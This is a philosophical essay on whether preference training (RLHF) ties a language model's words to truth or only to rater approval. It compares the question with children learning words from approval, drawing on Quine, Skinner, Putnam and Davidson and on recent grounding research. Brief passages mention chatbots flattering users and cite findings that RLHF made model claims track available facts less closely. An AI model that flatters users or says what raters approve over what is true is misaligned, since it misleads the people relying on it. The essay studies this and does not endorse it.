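# Do children learn words from approval too? Social feedback in language learning and the objection that trained models track approval, not truth

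## The objection that feedback teaches approval, not truth

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. Companies turn them into chatbots such as ChatGPT with further training, in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind they rate highly. Philosophers disagree about whether this further training connects the model's words to the world. Some think it does, because raters mark down false answers. Others think it cannot, because raters mark down only what they believe is false. This second view is the approval-versus-truth objection, which holds that training on human ratings makes a model's words track what raters endorse rather than what is true. "Approval" here means any positive response to what a learner says, such as praise, acceptance or a high rating.

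Children also learn to talk among people who praise, accept and correct what they say, so an argument against the model's words may apply to children's words too.

### Preference training

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers make a chatbot. Developers first pretrain a model on a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its processing, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then train it on sample conversations, and after that on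 human rankings of its answers, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones.

The training on human rankings is called preference training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets out the steps. Raters see pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a separate neural network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe fits these numbers so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

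P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88 per cent. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' choices.

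In either version, the model gets very little information from the rater. A rater may prefer answer A to answer B because A is true or because it is polite, but the record shows only that the rater preferred A. Only the pattern across many comparisons can distinguish the two reasons.

### Grounding and selected function

Grounding is whatever makes a word or an internal state be about a thing in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem for computers in 1990 by imagining a learner who has nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same problem for language models, which work on vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of the symbols older programs used. They point out that researchers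 have used "grounding" for five different links: from a word to a thing in the world, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to what a conversation partner understands, and to a store of recorded facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, solves the learner's problem. The other four connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them refers to the world.

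They also require that the link not depend on an interpreter. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace a word, the ants have written nothing, and any meaning comes from the person who reads it. Critics say the same of language models. Williams retells a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two desert islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then starts answering one islander in the other's place. It can send "coconut" at suitable moments, but nothing connects its signals to coconuts.

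A theory of grounding has to explain both what connects a belief or sentence to the world and how it can be false. Causation could supply the connection, as when smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, but it doesn't by itself explain error, since smoke can't be false. Many philosophers explain error by function. According to the theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a mental state represents depends at least partly on its selected function, which is what the state is for, as fixed by the effects that caused it to be kept during evolution, learning or training. This approach is called teleosemantics. Its core idea, as Papineau states it in *Teleosemantics*, is that a representation has the biological function of guiding behaviour in ways that suit a certain condition, and that condition is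 what the representation is true of.

The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark things flying past. Ancestral frogs with this disposition did well because those things were mostly flies, which fed them. The state in the frog's visual system therefore has the function of indicating flies, and it misrepresents when a stray pellet triggers it. Williams uses the case to show how precisely history can fix a function. "Small dark flying thing" and "fly" applied to much the same objects in the frogs' past, but the disposition persisted because those objects were flies, or at any rate nutritious. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed, even though the pellet was small, dark and flying.

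Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that learning from feedback, like evolution, gives "success" a non-arbitrary sense, because both strengthen some dispositions at the expense of others. The theory can then apply to language models.

### Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière posted *The Vector Grounding Problem* in April 2023 and published the final version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that a model trained on text alone can have internal states that are about the world. Such a state must carry information about something in the world, and selection must have kept it because it carries that information.

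They argue that models meet the condition on information because of where text comes from. People who live among fires, dogs and elections write about them, and the patterns in their writing reflect those things. A fire affects a model's weights only indirectly, through other people, but humans also rely on many indirect links of this kind. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, for example, but they can still have thoughts about it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that links through other people's language are no different in kind from many of our own. He locates the difficulty in the condition on selection, which requires a model to have functions directed at things in the world, because it is not obvious that training on text could give it any.

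Pretraining does not obviously help. As Williams observes, it strengthens whatever continuation is statistically likely, even when that continuation is false. Preference training looks different. If a company instructs raters to prefer accurate answers, an answer's success depends partly on whether it is true, and an internal state that helps the model give true answers survives training because of the information it carries. In their summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this their most straightforward argument. They argue more tentatively that pretraining may suffice in narrow domains such as board games. Williams likewise takes RLHF to select answers for their meaning and not just their form.

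The claim holds only where accuracy is one of the things raters reward. It also concerns only what internal states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language, have minds or have any conception of truth.

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model, is a "relatively marginal procedure". Base models are impressive without it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning alone gave a model's words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate matters. Many simple animals have states that represent things, and a complicated system might produce remarkable output with no such states. A small adjustment can be enough to give words meaning if it introduces a new standard of success. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend on a historical question about what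 the adjustment actually selected for.

The account's own example shows how much depends on a model's training history. Two models end up with exactly the same weights, one through pretraining and preference training, the other through pretraining alone and an astonishing coincidence. They would behave identically, yet on this account the states that preference training grounds in the first model would be ungrounded in the second. So if ratings select for something other than truth, the truth of a model's answers would not be enough to support the argument.

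### The premises of the objection

The approval-versus-truth objection is that ratings do select for something else. One can set it out as follows.

1. Preference training keeps or changes a model's internal states according to the ratings that its answers receive.
2. A rating depends on what the rater believes. The facts affect it only by way of those beliefs.
3. Belief and fact can part, because some of what raters believe is false.
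4. Where they part, the answer that agrees with the rater gets the better rating and the true answer gets the worse one.
5. The function of a state is fixed by the effects that caused training to keep it.
6. Therefore preference training selects for agreement with raters, and the model's words answer to what raters endorse, not to how things are.

Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in Bucharest, gives the fullest statement of this reasoning in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, which replies directly to Coelho Mollo and Millière. On this account, raters judge an answer against their own beliefs. Those beliefs may come from a lifetime of dealing with the world, but the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less probable, so the training selects for "text that satisfies grounded evaluators". Cojocariu concedes that raters apply standards such as factual accuracy and that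 these standards come from contact with the world, but objects that the raters, not the model, have that contact. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly is also the animal that needs it. In preference training, the model undergoes the selection while the raters supply the standard.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a related conclusion within teleosemantics. It argues that the internal states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects representation "toward human beliefs", as people express them in text and in their annotations of a model's output. This conclusion is milder than Cojocariu's because human beliefs are part of the world. A model whose states represent them represents something beyond words,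 but still the wrong thing, since it represents what people think about Poland rather than Poland itself. The paper does not treat this result as a disaster for models, because it also argues that a system can understand things without being directed at the world.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) presents a looser version of the objection, in which models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and ratings, and people can easily distort those truths. This supports the premises about belief but does not establish the conclusion, because a channel that sometimes distorts information can still carry it, as a bad telephone line does.

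Few people would dispute that ratings shape the model or that raters hold some false beliefs. The premise that ratings depend on what raters believe also holds when raters can look things up. A rater who checks an encyclopaedia gives a better-informed rating, but only because the encyclopaedia changes what the rater believes. In the notation of probability, P(rating | belief, fact) = P(rating | belief), which means that once the belief is given, the fact makes no further difference. If anything, ratings track the truth less closely than this premise implies, because raters also respond to tone and reassurance. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF the statistical association between the facts available to a model and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

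The objection depends mainly on its premise about function, and the frog example supports the critic on this point. Flies and small dark specks went together in the frogs' past, but the detector's function is to detect flies because only the specks that were flies fed the frogs. In a model's training, true answers and answers that raters believe have mostly gone together too, but an answer gets the full reward if raters believe it and none if they don't, whether or not it is true. By the same test, the model has a detector of raters' opinions.

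A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters believe Paris is the capital of France because it is, so the fact helps explain why they reward "Paris" and therefore why training kept the states behind that answer. The critic has picked the cause nearest to the model and called it the function, and it is fair to ask why that cause should count rather than the one before it. But the defender also needs a reason for stopping at the fact, because "training kept it because of its effects" does not by itself settle how far back to look. I would not call this a refutation of either side, since how far back to look is the point on which they differ.

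The objection concerns only the standard by which a model's words count as right or wrong, not how often they meet it, so it could still hold for a model that was an excellent source of truths about chemistry. Millière and Buckner warn of a "redescription fallacy", the inference from "developers pretrained this system to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens". Inferring from the role of ratings that all a model does is please people would be the same mistake.

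### Cause, evidence and meaning

People who discuss feedback often confuse three claims. The first is that feedback is a cause of learning, so the learner speaks as it does because of the responses it got. The second is that feedback is evidence of correct use, just as a teacher's tick is evidence that a sum is right. The third is that feedback determines what a word means, so that approval is what makes a use correct.

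A case adapted from Williams shows how approval and truth can differ. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and the news has hardly spread. Williams uses this to contrast truth with prediction, since "Warsaw" is still the most likely word to follow "the capital city of Poland is" but is now the wrong answer. To extend the case to approval, suppose that a rater who has not heard the news prefers the answer "Warsaw" to "Kraków". The reward model comes to score "Warsaw" higher, and the language model becomes more likely to give it. "Warsaw" is then the correct answer by the standard of approval, even though the true answer is "Kraków".

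The claim about cause holds here because the rating made the model more likely to say "Warsaw", and would have done so even if the rater had decided by tossing a coin. The claim about evidence holds as a general rule, because raters usually know which city is a country's capital, but in this case the evidence is misleading. Calling it misleading means judging the rating against a separate standard, which is where the capital actually is. The claim about meaning would remove that standard. If approval determines the correct use of "capital of Poland", then the model has made no error and the rating could not have misled anyone.

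The objection depends on the claim about meaning, because Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that ratings cause a model to answer as it does and that they are fallible evidence of truth. Their own argument depends on both points. To get from cause to meaning, the critic uses the theory of selected function, which derives a standard of correctness from why a state persisted. A philosopher who rejects that theory can agree that ratings shaped every answer a chatbot gives and deny that anything follows about what its words mean, but will then need another account of how words come to be about things, for both models and people.

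The tu quoque (Latin for "you too") reply is that children also learn words from other people's approval, and that parents, like raters, can approve only of what they think is right. If this means that a model's words track approval and not truth, the same is true of a child's words.

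## The reply that children also learn words from approval

The tu quoque reply belongs to a broader position, the parity view. It holds that children and feedback-trained models depend on approval in the same way, so either both have words that are about the world or neither does. The view depends on an account in which approval teaches children words. Decades before anyone trained a chatbot, two behaviourists gave such an account, explaining speech by the rewards and penalties that follow it.

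### Quine and Skinner on learning by reward

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher Quine (1960) described language as "a social art" whose learners rely entirely on cues that other people can also observe. In his simplest example, a learner says "red", and other people reward the word if they see the learner looking at something red and penalise it if they see the learner looking at something else. Quine admits that real speech is messier, since "red" usually appears in longer sentences or in answer to a question, but the example shows what approval is based on. The person who approves, whom Quine calls the critic, looks at the object and finds it red, so the red light that reaches the critic's own eye is part of the reason for the approval. "Ouch" is different, because the critic can't feel the learner's pain. People reward "ouch" when the learner winces or has visibly taken a blow, and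 the learner goes on to say it correctly even of pains that nobody else could detect.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner had already described this kind of learning in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). He used the term "tact" for a word that a thing evokes in a speaker because other people have reinforced the word in that thing's presence. For example, a child says "doll" when a doll is in view, and an adult says "That's right." Skinner contrasted the tact with the "mand", a demand such as "Milk!", which is reinforced when somebody hands over the milk. Much the same approval follows a correct tact whatever it names, so the word comes to depend much more on what is there than on what the child wants. On this account, the thing comes to control the word through approval, so a word learned from approval can still track the world.

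Quine gives a more exact example with the word "square". Several people look at a square tile from different places, so the four-sided image in each eye is skewed differently. The easiest rule for a learner would be to say "square" whenever the image in the eye is square. But other people, standing elsewhere, encourage "square" for square tiles seen from any angle, so the learner adopts that rule instead. Quine calls this the objective pull. It bears on the dispute over selected function, which was over how far back along a chain of causes to look for what a state is about. In Quine's example, the need to satisfy other people leads the learner to use the word for the tile, which is further back in the chain than the image. This is probably the best argument for the parity view, because approval here makes a word more objective than the learner would have made it alone.

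In a further example, society uses the same rewards to teach the word "red" to two men, one with normal vision and one who can't tell red from green by colour alone. Both become fairly good at applying the word to red things. The colour-blind man relies on a laborious combination of brightness, saturation, shape and setting, which leads him to call boiled lobsters red but not live ones. Quine compares speakers of a language to bushes that gardeners have trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs inside. A defender of parity can use this to argue that a model can master a word even if its insides are strange. But the example also helps the critic, because the rewards determined only the two men's verdicts, not how they reached them. If a model reached its verdicts by working out what raters believed, the ratings it received would not show this.

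Approval of this kind explains only the beginnings of speech. In *The Roots of Reference*, Quine (1973) thought it was easy enough to explain how people learn observation sentences, short remarks such as "Red" that anyone present can check. Talk of objects is harder to explain, because the child has to master "same", "another", "that" and the plural "-s". In Quine's account, the child learns these together, adjusting each to the others, until the whole pattern of use matches society's.

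### The objection applied to a child

The reasoning behind the approval-versus-truth objection applies to children as well as to computers. Suppose that a girl sees a fox in the garden at dusk and says "fox". Her father mistakes it for the neighbour's dog and says "No, dog." His correction makes her a little less likely to say "fox" the next time she sees such an animal. The animal affects his correction only through what he believes it is. Because his belief is false, he corrects the true answer, and he would have praised "dog". If the function of a state depends on the effects that caused learning to keep it, then parents select for agreement with themselves, just as raters do. By this reasoning, the girl's word "fox" applies correctly to whatever her parents endorse as a fox, so she was wrong about the animal.

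Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. The girl was right and her father was wrong, even though he judged by what seemed true to him. Quine allows that a critic may even approve "red" on indirect evidence, without seeing the object. Such a critic is in much the same position as a rater outside Poland who judges an answer about the country.

The tu quoque reply can use the girl defensively or positively, and the two uses need very different support. The defensive version is that the objection proves too much, since it would count against her as well. The positive version is that since feedback taught her words that are about the world, it can do the same for a model.

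### The defensive form

To reach a conclusion about models, the critic needs a general premise about learners. Let A(x) mean that approval trained the words of learner x, and let T(x) mean that those words answer to how things are. The premise is then:

For every learner x, if A(x), then not T(x).

The girl is a counterexample to the premise that training on approval produces words that track approval rather than truth. She learned her words through approval, yet whether she uses them correctly depends on how things are. So the premise is false, and the critic can't use it against a model.

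This argument works only if the facts determine whether what children say is correct, and if approval trains children in the same sense that ratings train models. It doesn't depend on any favourable claim about models, so someone could use the defensive form and still believe, for other reasons, that a chatbot's words mean nothing.

Logic textbooks list the reply "you too" as a fallacy, and it is one when people use it as an excuse. If a doctor advises a smoker to stop, the fact that the doctor also smokes doesn't make cigarettes any safer. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters its users, the fact that people flatter each other doesn't excuse it.

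The defensive form instead tests a general premise against a case the critic already accepts. Suppose a lawyer argues that a witness can't have seen the accident because the witness wears glasses, and someone points out that the lawyer also wears glasses and sees perfectly well. The remark would be a poor excuse for bad eyesight, but it is a good reason to doubt that people who wear glasses can't see accidents. The girl is the same kind of counterexample in the argument about approval. A critic could avoid it by accepting that her words also track only approval, but would then have to say that her father was right about the fox.

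A better response is to narrow the premise. The critic looks for some feature F that children have and models lack, and says:

For every learner x, if A(x) and not F(x), then not T(x).

The girl has F, so she is no longer a counterexample. One such difference is enough to defeat the defensive form, which relies entirely on the counterexample. But the difference must be relevant, so F has to help explain how words come to refer to things. Children have milk teeth and models don't, but that doesn't help explain how "fox" comes to refer to foxes. Proponents of the asymmetry view suggest perception and practical success, which means achieving one's aims by acting on one's beliefs.

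Even if the defensive form fails in this way, the critic now has to show that F matters to meaning and that models lack it. The original objection mentioned only approval, belief and function. Cojocariu already provides some of this further argument by stressing that the raters have contact with the world and the model does not, so the counterexample weakens Cojocariu's version less than the bare objection.

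### The argument from deference

An obvious difference is that the girl could see the fox. Defenders of parity reply that adults use many words for things they have never seen and could not recognise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1975. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" the word referred to elms, because he relied on other people who could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Most speakers rely on botanists to identify elms and on chemists to identify uranium.

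Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the idea to language models through the example of "enriched uranium", a term most people learn from others who also learned it from someone else. On their account, a model trained on human writing is another link in this chain. They add that a speaker can need other people to acquire a word without needing them to interpret it afterwards. Harnad's problem concerned words that have meaning only because somebody interprets them, which is not the case when a person who learned "uranium" at school uses the word.

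Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, ask how the octopus on the telegraph cable is any worse placed to learn about the islands than people are to learn about viruses and quarks, which scientists study through numbers and graphs on a screen. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that evidence is whatever knowledge people use to reach further knowledge. Newton's evidence for the law of gravity included Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses, which Kepler had inferred from Tycho Brahe's observations. A person can also know the melting point of lead long after forgetting the experience of learning it. Evidence therefore need not include direct experience, and with enough time the octopus might know what was happening on land. Gomes and Shyam limit this claim to knowledge that people can state in sentences, and they concede that a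 language model can't know how to ride a bicycle.

Their argument does not fully answer the approval-versus-truth objection because it assumes that beliefs are already about something. A belief can be knowledge about lead only if it is already about lead. Bird's chain from Brahe to Newton shows how people who have thoughts about planets can get more of them, but not how the octopus's states came to be about islands.

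Deference undermines one step in the objection. The critic argues that because the facts affect the ratings only through what raters believe, the model's words are about those beliefs. But a pupil might learn everything she knows about uranium from a chemistry teacher, so that the facts about uranium affect her marks only through the teacher's beliefs. If the teacher has the melting point wrong, a pupil who repeats it gets full marks but is still wrong, because her word "uranium" refers to the metal. Learning a word through other people's beliefs therefore does not by itself make it a word about those beliefs.

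It is less clear that a learner could borrow every word in this way, and Quine's account of "molecule" suggests a reason for doubt. People can't point to molecules, so they learn the word partly by description, as something smaller than anything they can see. But they learned "smaller" from things in view, such as a gnat beside a bee, and then extended it. Quine compares a body of theory to an arch, in which the upper blocks rest on one another and ultimately on base blocks, which are connected directly to what people see and hear. The pupil's "uranium" is an upper block, but she also has "metal", "heavy" and "yellow", which she can apply by looking and lifting. A model trained only on text has no words of that kind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now grant that such complete dependence on other people differs substantially from the biological case.

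A defender of parity can answer that a speaker could borrow every word, as long as somebody in the community can recognise the things the words refer to, such as uranium. Putnam's examples can't settle this, because all the speakers in them have plenty of words that they did not borrow. Putnam couldn't pick out an elm, but he could pick out a tree. Philosophers also commonly hold that a borrower must intend to use the word as others use it, and whether anything in a model plays the part of that intention is a further question.

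Deference also differs from approval. Someone who takes a botanist's word is accepting testimony, and the closest thing to testimony in a model's training is the pretraining text, which records what other people have said. A rating is a response to what the learner says. The argument from deference therefore supports the parity view on how information about the world can reach a learner, but it gives no reason to think that approval is what makes the learner's words refer to the world.

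### The positive form

The positive form of the reply needs that reason. It runs from children to models: children's words are about the world, and children learned them through approval, so approval can make words refer to the world, and preference training provides approval.

The case of the girl shows that learning words from approval does not prevent them from being about things, but it does not show that approval connects them to those things. Children also learn to talk while they are teething, and nobody thinks that teething gives their words meaning. To extend the argument from the girl to a model, one would have to identify a further condition under which words trained by approval are about the world, and then show that models meet it. If that condition included seeing the things that people talk about, a model trained on text would not meet it.

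Quine's "square" is the best available evidence that approval helps connect words to things, since other people's encouragement leads the learner to apply the word to the tile rather than the image. But that learner is looking at the tile, and approval selects among the rules the learner could form about what is in view. The same is true of "red", and even with "ouch" the learner has the pain and someone else supplies the verdict. A rater who prefers "Kraków" to "Warsaw" also supplies a verdict, but on a piece of text, to a learner that has only text. The critic and the defender disagree about whether approval can connect words to things under those conditions, and the example of children assumes more favourable ones. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who helped Quine with the drafts of *Word and Object*, later used his own example of a rewarded child to ask what else the situation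 must contain.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from fine-tuning could supply the missing support, because on their account rewarding accuracy might give internal states a function directed at the world. But the support would come from their theory of function, and the comparison with children would add little more than an illustration.

### RLHF as a model of child language learning

Some cognitive scientists have compared RLHF with childhood for a different reason. They want to know whether RLHF can help explain how children learn to speak. Their work bears on the positive form, because the analogy between models and children would be closer if feedback changed both in similar ways.

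Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) make the comparison in a position paper, *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*. They propose that a pretrained model is an idealised learner from exposure, and that RLHF is an "idealized language feedback" that brings the learner closer to a community's expectations. They relate this proposal to a long dispute in linguistics about feedback. Skinner gave feedback a central place in language learning, Noam Chomsky attacked his account in 1959, and for decades afterwards many linguists held that feedback contributes little or nothing to a child's grammar. If those linguists were right, the parity view would be wrong about children, so it matters what caregivers approve and how much children need that approval. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues side with more recent researchers, who count a smile,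 a nod or a request to repeat something as feedback, along with open correction.

Their experiment used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, one without RLHF and one with it. Each had to continue openings such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People tend to make mistakes when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. Across nine types of sentence, the accuracy of the version without RLHF was unrelated to people's accuracy, with a correlation of −0.04, while the correlation for the version with RLHF was 0.86. The match with people improved partly because the version with RLHF made more mistakes on some sentences. On sentences like the one about the dog and the cats, the version without RLHF chose the right verb 97 per cent of the time and the version with RLHF 28 per cent.

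*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, an earlier conference abstract by the same group (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024), has a wider scope. It compares the original GPT-3 with a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained with RLHF, on verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version's answers were again closest to people's, including their errors, and were less certain where people's answers varied more.

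These results show that feedback can change how a model speaks, which both sides already accept. They support the positive form less than the title of the abstract might suggest. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues think feedback is unlikely to cause people's agreement errors, so the model and people probably make the same mistakes for different reasons. They suggest that the errors were already in the training text and that raters unknowingly preferred answers containing them. If that is right, a critic can cite the experiment too, since feedback would have moved the model away from the correct verb and towards what raters let pass. Grammar is also a favourable subject for the parity view, because a community's usage largely determines what is grammatical but does not determine facts such as where the capital of Poland is.

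Xu, Ralston and colleagues came closer to a child's situation in *Wanting to be Understood*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference. They built a small language model, with fewer than three million weights, and pretrained it on about 725,000 words that parents had spoken to infants up to twelve months old. The model then played a child in conversation with Google's Gemini, which played the parent, in about 200 imaginary play scenes. After each of the child's turns, Gemini also scored the utterance from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand, and a learning algorithm adjusted the small model to earn higher scores.

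The child model's scores rose during training and its utterances became more like real children's, but its grasp of language hardly changed. It gave the right form of an invented word, such as "wugs" for more than one "wug", in 5 of 11 cases before the conversations and in 4 afterwards. It picked the odd one out of three words, such as "mommy", "banana" and "baby", 51 per cent of the time before and 52 per cent after, where guessing would give 33. Most of what the model had learned about how words relate came from the parents' speech alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may matter more for the practical side of communication than for the structure of language.

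Gemini supplied both the reward and the main measure of improvement, so the rise in scores partly shows that the child had learned to say what Gemini rated highly. The similarity to real children's speech is better evidence, because the child's reward did not depend on it. Neither measure tests whether what the child says is true. The scale rewarded utterances for being clear and specific, so a child who said clearly that the ball was under the bed could score well even if the ball was somewhere else.

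## Davidson's triangle of two speakers and a shared world

In Quine's examples, the learner and the critic both have the red thing or the square tile in front of them. Davidson thought that a creature's words and thoughts are about particular things only because another creature reacts to the same things, so the shared object does more than make words easier to learn. He called this idea triangulation, in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other's reactions to it. *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001) collects the essays in which he developed the idea from 1982 onwards.

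In Davidson's main example, one of the two creatures is an adult who rewards a child for saying the right word. If he is right, the adult's response is part of what makes the child's word refer to a table. This seems to favour the parity view. But the triangle also requires the table, and it is not obvious what could take its place for a model trained on text.

### The child who says "table"

The example comes from "The Second Person" (1992), in which Davidson asks whether a person's first language could be one that nobody else understood. A child babbles, and when it happens to make a sound like "table" with a table plainly in view, an adult rewards it. After enough repetitions, the child says "table" when there are tables around. A dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to salivate at the bell in much the same way. Both cases depend on generalisation, because reward could teach them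 nothing unless the dog found one ring similar to another and the child found one table similar to another.

Psychologists had already noticed a difficulty with such descriptions. The table is a distal (distant) cause of the child's word. Proximal (near) causes, such as the light that reaches the eye and the activity of the nerves behind it, come between the table and the word. It is unclear why we should say that the child is responding to the table and not to the light. The light even seems to be the better candidate, because the child would still say "table" if someone produced the same light without a table, but would not respond to a table in the dark. The dispute over selected function depends on a similar choice between near and distant causes.

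Davidson answers that people say the child is responding to tables because of what people themselves find similar. There are three patterns of similarity in the example:

- The child finds tables similar, and says much the same thing near each of them.
- The adult also finds tables similar.
- The adult finds the child's responses similar, and hears its slightly different noises as one word.

One line of the triangle runs from the child towards whatever prompts its word, and another runs from the adult towards whatever the adult notices on the same occasions. The lines meet at the table rather than at the child's retina, because the adult isn't responding to the child's retina. The adult also couldn't easily group the child's responses by the light that causes them, since people can't see light on its way to someone else's eye. Even if they could, they might find nothing common to the many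 patterns of light except that tables produce them.

Davidson argues that without a second creature there would be no fact about what a child is responding to, not just no way to discover it. If a creature had always been alone, nothing about it would settle whether it was responding to events at its skin or to distant objects. This conflicts with teleosemantics, on which a frog's visual state is about flies whether or not anything else is watching the frog. A critic who uses the frog to argue that models track opinion therefore can't simply add Davidson's argument to the case.

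Davidson says in a footnote that nothing depends on the example's amateur psychology of babbling and rewards. The important facts are that people generalise in one way rather than another, and that different people do so alike. "Epistemology Externalized" describes the exchange more fully. Teacher and learner both respond to the situation; the teacher also responds to the learner's sounds, and the learner to the teacher's reactions. Approval matters because it shows the learner how the teacher groups things, and presumably a frown or a puzzled look could do the same. The two don't even have to use the same words. Saul Kripke tied meaning to speaking as others do, and Davidson replies by imagining a world with only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, who understand each other.

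### Where the idea of error comes from

The point where the two lines meet determines what the child is responding to, but it does not give the child any idea of an object. The dog has no such idea, although people can triangulate on the bell with it just as well. Davidson thought that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be false. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has in a sense made a mistake, but it can't think that it has. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised, and he sees that his belief did not match what was there. According to Davidson, a creature that could never be surprised in this way would have no beliefs.

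In "Rational Animals" (1982), he explained the source of this idea by an analogy with surveying. Someone bolted to one spot can tell in which direction a tree lies but not how far away it is. Someone who can move can sight the tree from two positions and calculate the distance:

distance = b × sin α × sin β / sin(α + β)

Here b is the distance between the two positions along the baseline, and α and β are the angles between the baseline and the two lines of sight. If the positions are 100 metres apart and both angles are 60 degrees, the tree is about 87 metres from the baseline. If both sightings come from the same spot, b is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the tree could be at any distance. Davidson suggested that a creature alone is like the person bolted down. In his analogy, it needs a second point of view to distinguish how things are from how they seem, and language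 provides the baseline between the two points of view. He offered this as an analogy because, as he admitted, he did not know how to prove that the idea of truth could come from nowhere else.

"The Emergence of Thought" (1997) describes how the second point of view might work. Suppose a child has learned to expect a table whenever its mother says "table". One day she says it and the child sees no table. The child's expectation has failed, and either the child or the mother may have made a mistake. Nothing in the situation requires the idea of a mistake until their two reactions differ. Davidson adds that the others may be the ones in error, so agreement does not define truth but only "creates the space for its application".

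Many animals triangulate without having this idea. Each fish in a school reacts almost at once to the movements of the others. Some monkeys have separate alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and a monkey that hears a call takes the right precaution even if it has not seen the danger. Davidson thinks fish and monkeys don't have beliefs, because they can't tell one another that something is so. He thinks only language connects two creatures strongly enough for either to form a judgement about the world.

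Davidson also asks why people's agreement should have anything to do with truth, since two people could agree and both be wrong. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" he answers that whatever ordinarily causes people to use their simplest words also determines what those words mean. Anyone may mistake a particular shadow for a table, but people can't be wrong about tables in general, because "table" means whatever ordinarily prompts them to say it. If he is right, raters can't be wrong about everything at once. The objection that trained models track approval rather than truth still stands, because it requires only that some of the raters' beliefs are false.

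### Two people watching television

Ludwig (2011) doubts in *Triangulation Triangulated* that adding a second creature narrows down the causes. Two people watching the television news exclaim at the same moment. The picture on the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the signal that carried it, the activity in the studio and the events reported. Davidson once suggested choosing the nearest shared cause. Ludwig (2020) points out in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* that this would be the light just in front of the screen, which nobody thinks the viewers are exclaiming about.

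The television example makes a general problem easy to see. Any event has a vast number of earlier causes, linked in many chains. When two people look at a cow and say "cow", whatever produced the cow is also a common cause of what they say. Watching the pair for longer does not help, because similar chains lie behind every evening's news and every cow. Ludwig finds the same problem with the responses. Two utterances are alike in some ways and different in others, so someone has to decide which similarities count.

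Davidson would reply that people don't have to decide, because evolution has made cows, and not stretches of light, stand out for them, so they group cows together without effort. Ludwig agrees that people rely on this when they interpret one another, but argues that Davidson can't appeal to it. Davidson held that public facts about behaviour and surroundings settle what a speaker means, whereas what stands out for someone is a fact about that person's psychology. The assumption that another creature notices the same things might also be false, since some animals navigate by smells and sounds that people barely notice.

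The objection damages the claim that triangulation explains how any thought gets its object. It does much less damage to a claim about children. A child and its parent belong to the same species, so we can safely assume that they find similar things similar, and the parent's reactions can then help settle what the child's word is about. We can't take that similarity for granted with a rater and a language model. A model might sort answers just as raters do by using features of the text that no rater would notice, much as Quine's colour-blind man sorted red things by brightness and shape.

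### One creature looking twice

If the second person's role is to supply another point of view, a creature might supply one for itself by moving. Ludwig imagines seeing what looks like a man on a hillside, then walking closer and finding a tree. People do not turn into trees, so he has to give up one of his beliefs, and he can do so without consulting anyone. O'Madagain, in *Davidson and Husserl on the Social Origin of Our Concept of Objectivity*, makes the same point with someone who expects all red berries to be sweet and bites into a sour one. Looking again could also help to locate the object. A creature that sees a table, walks round it and then touches it has responded several times to the same thing, though the light was different each time.

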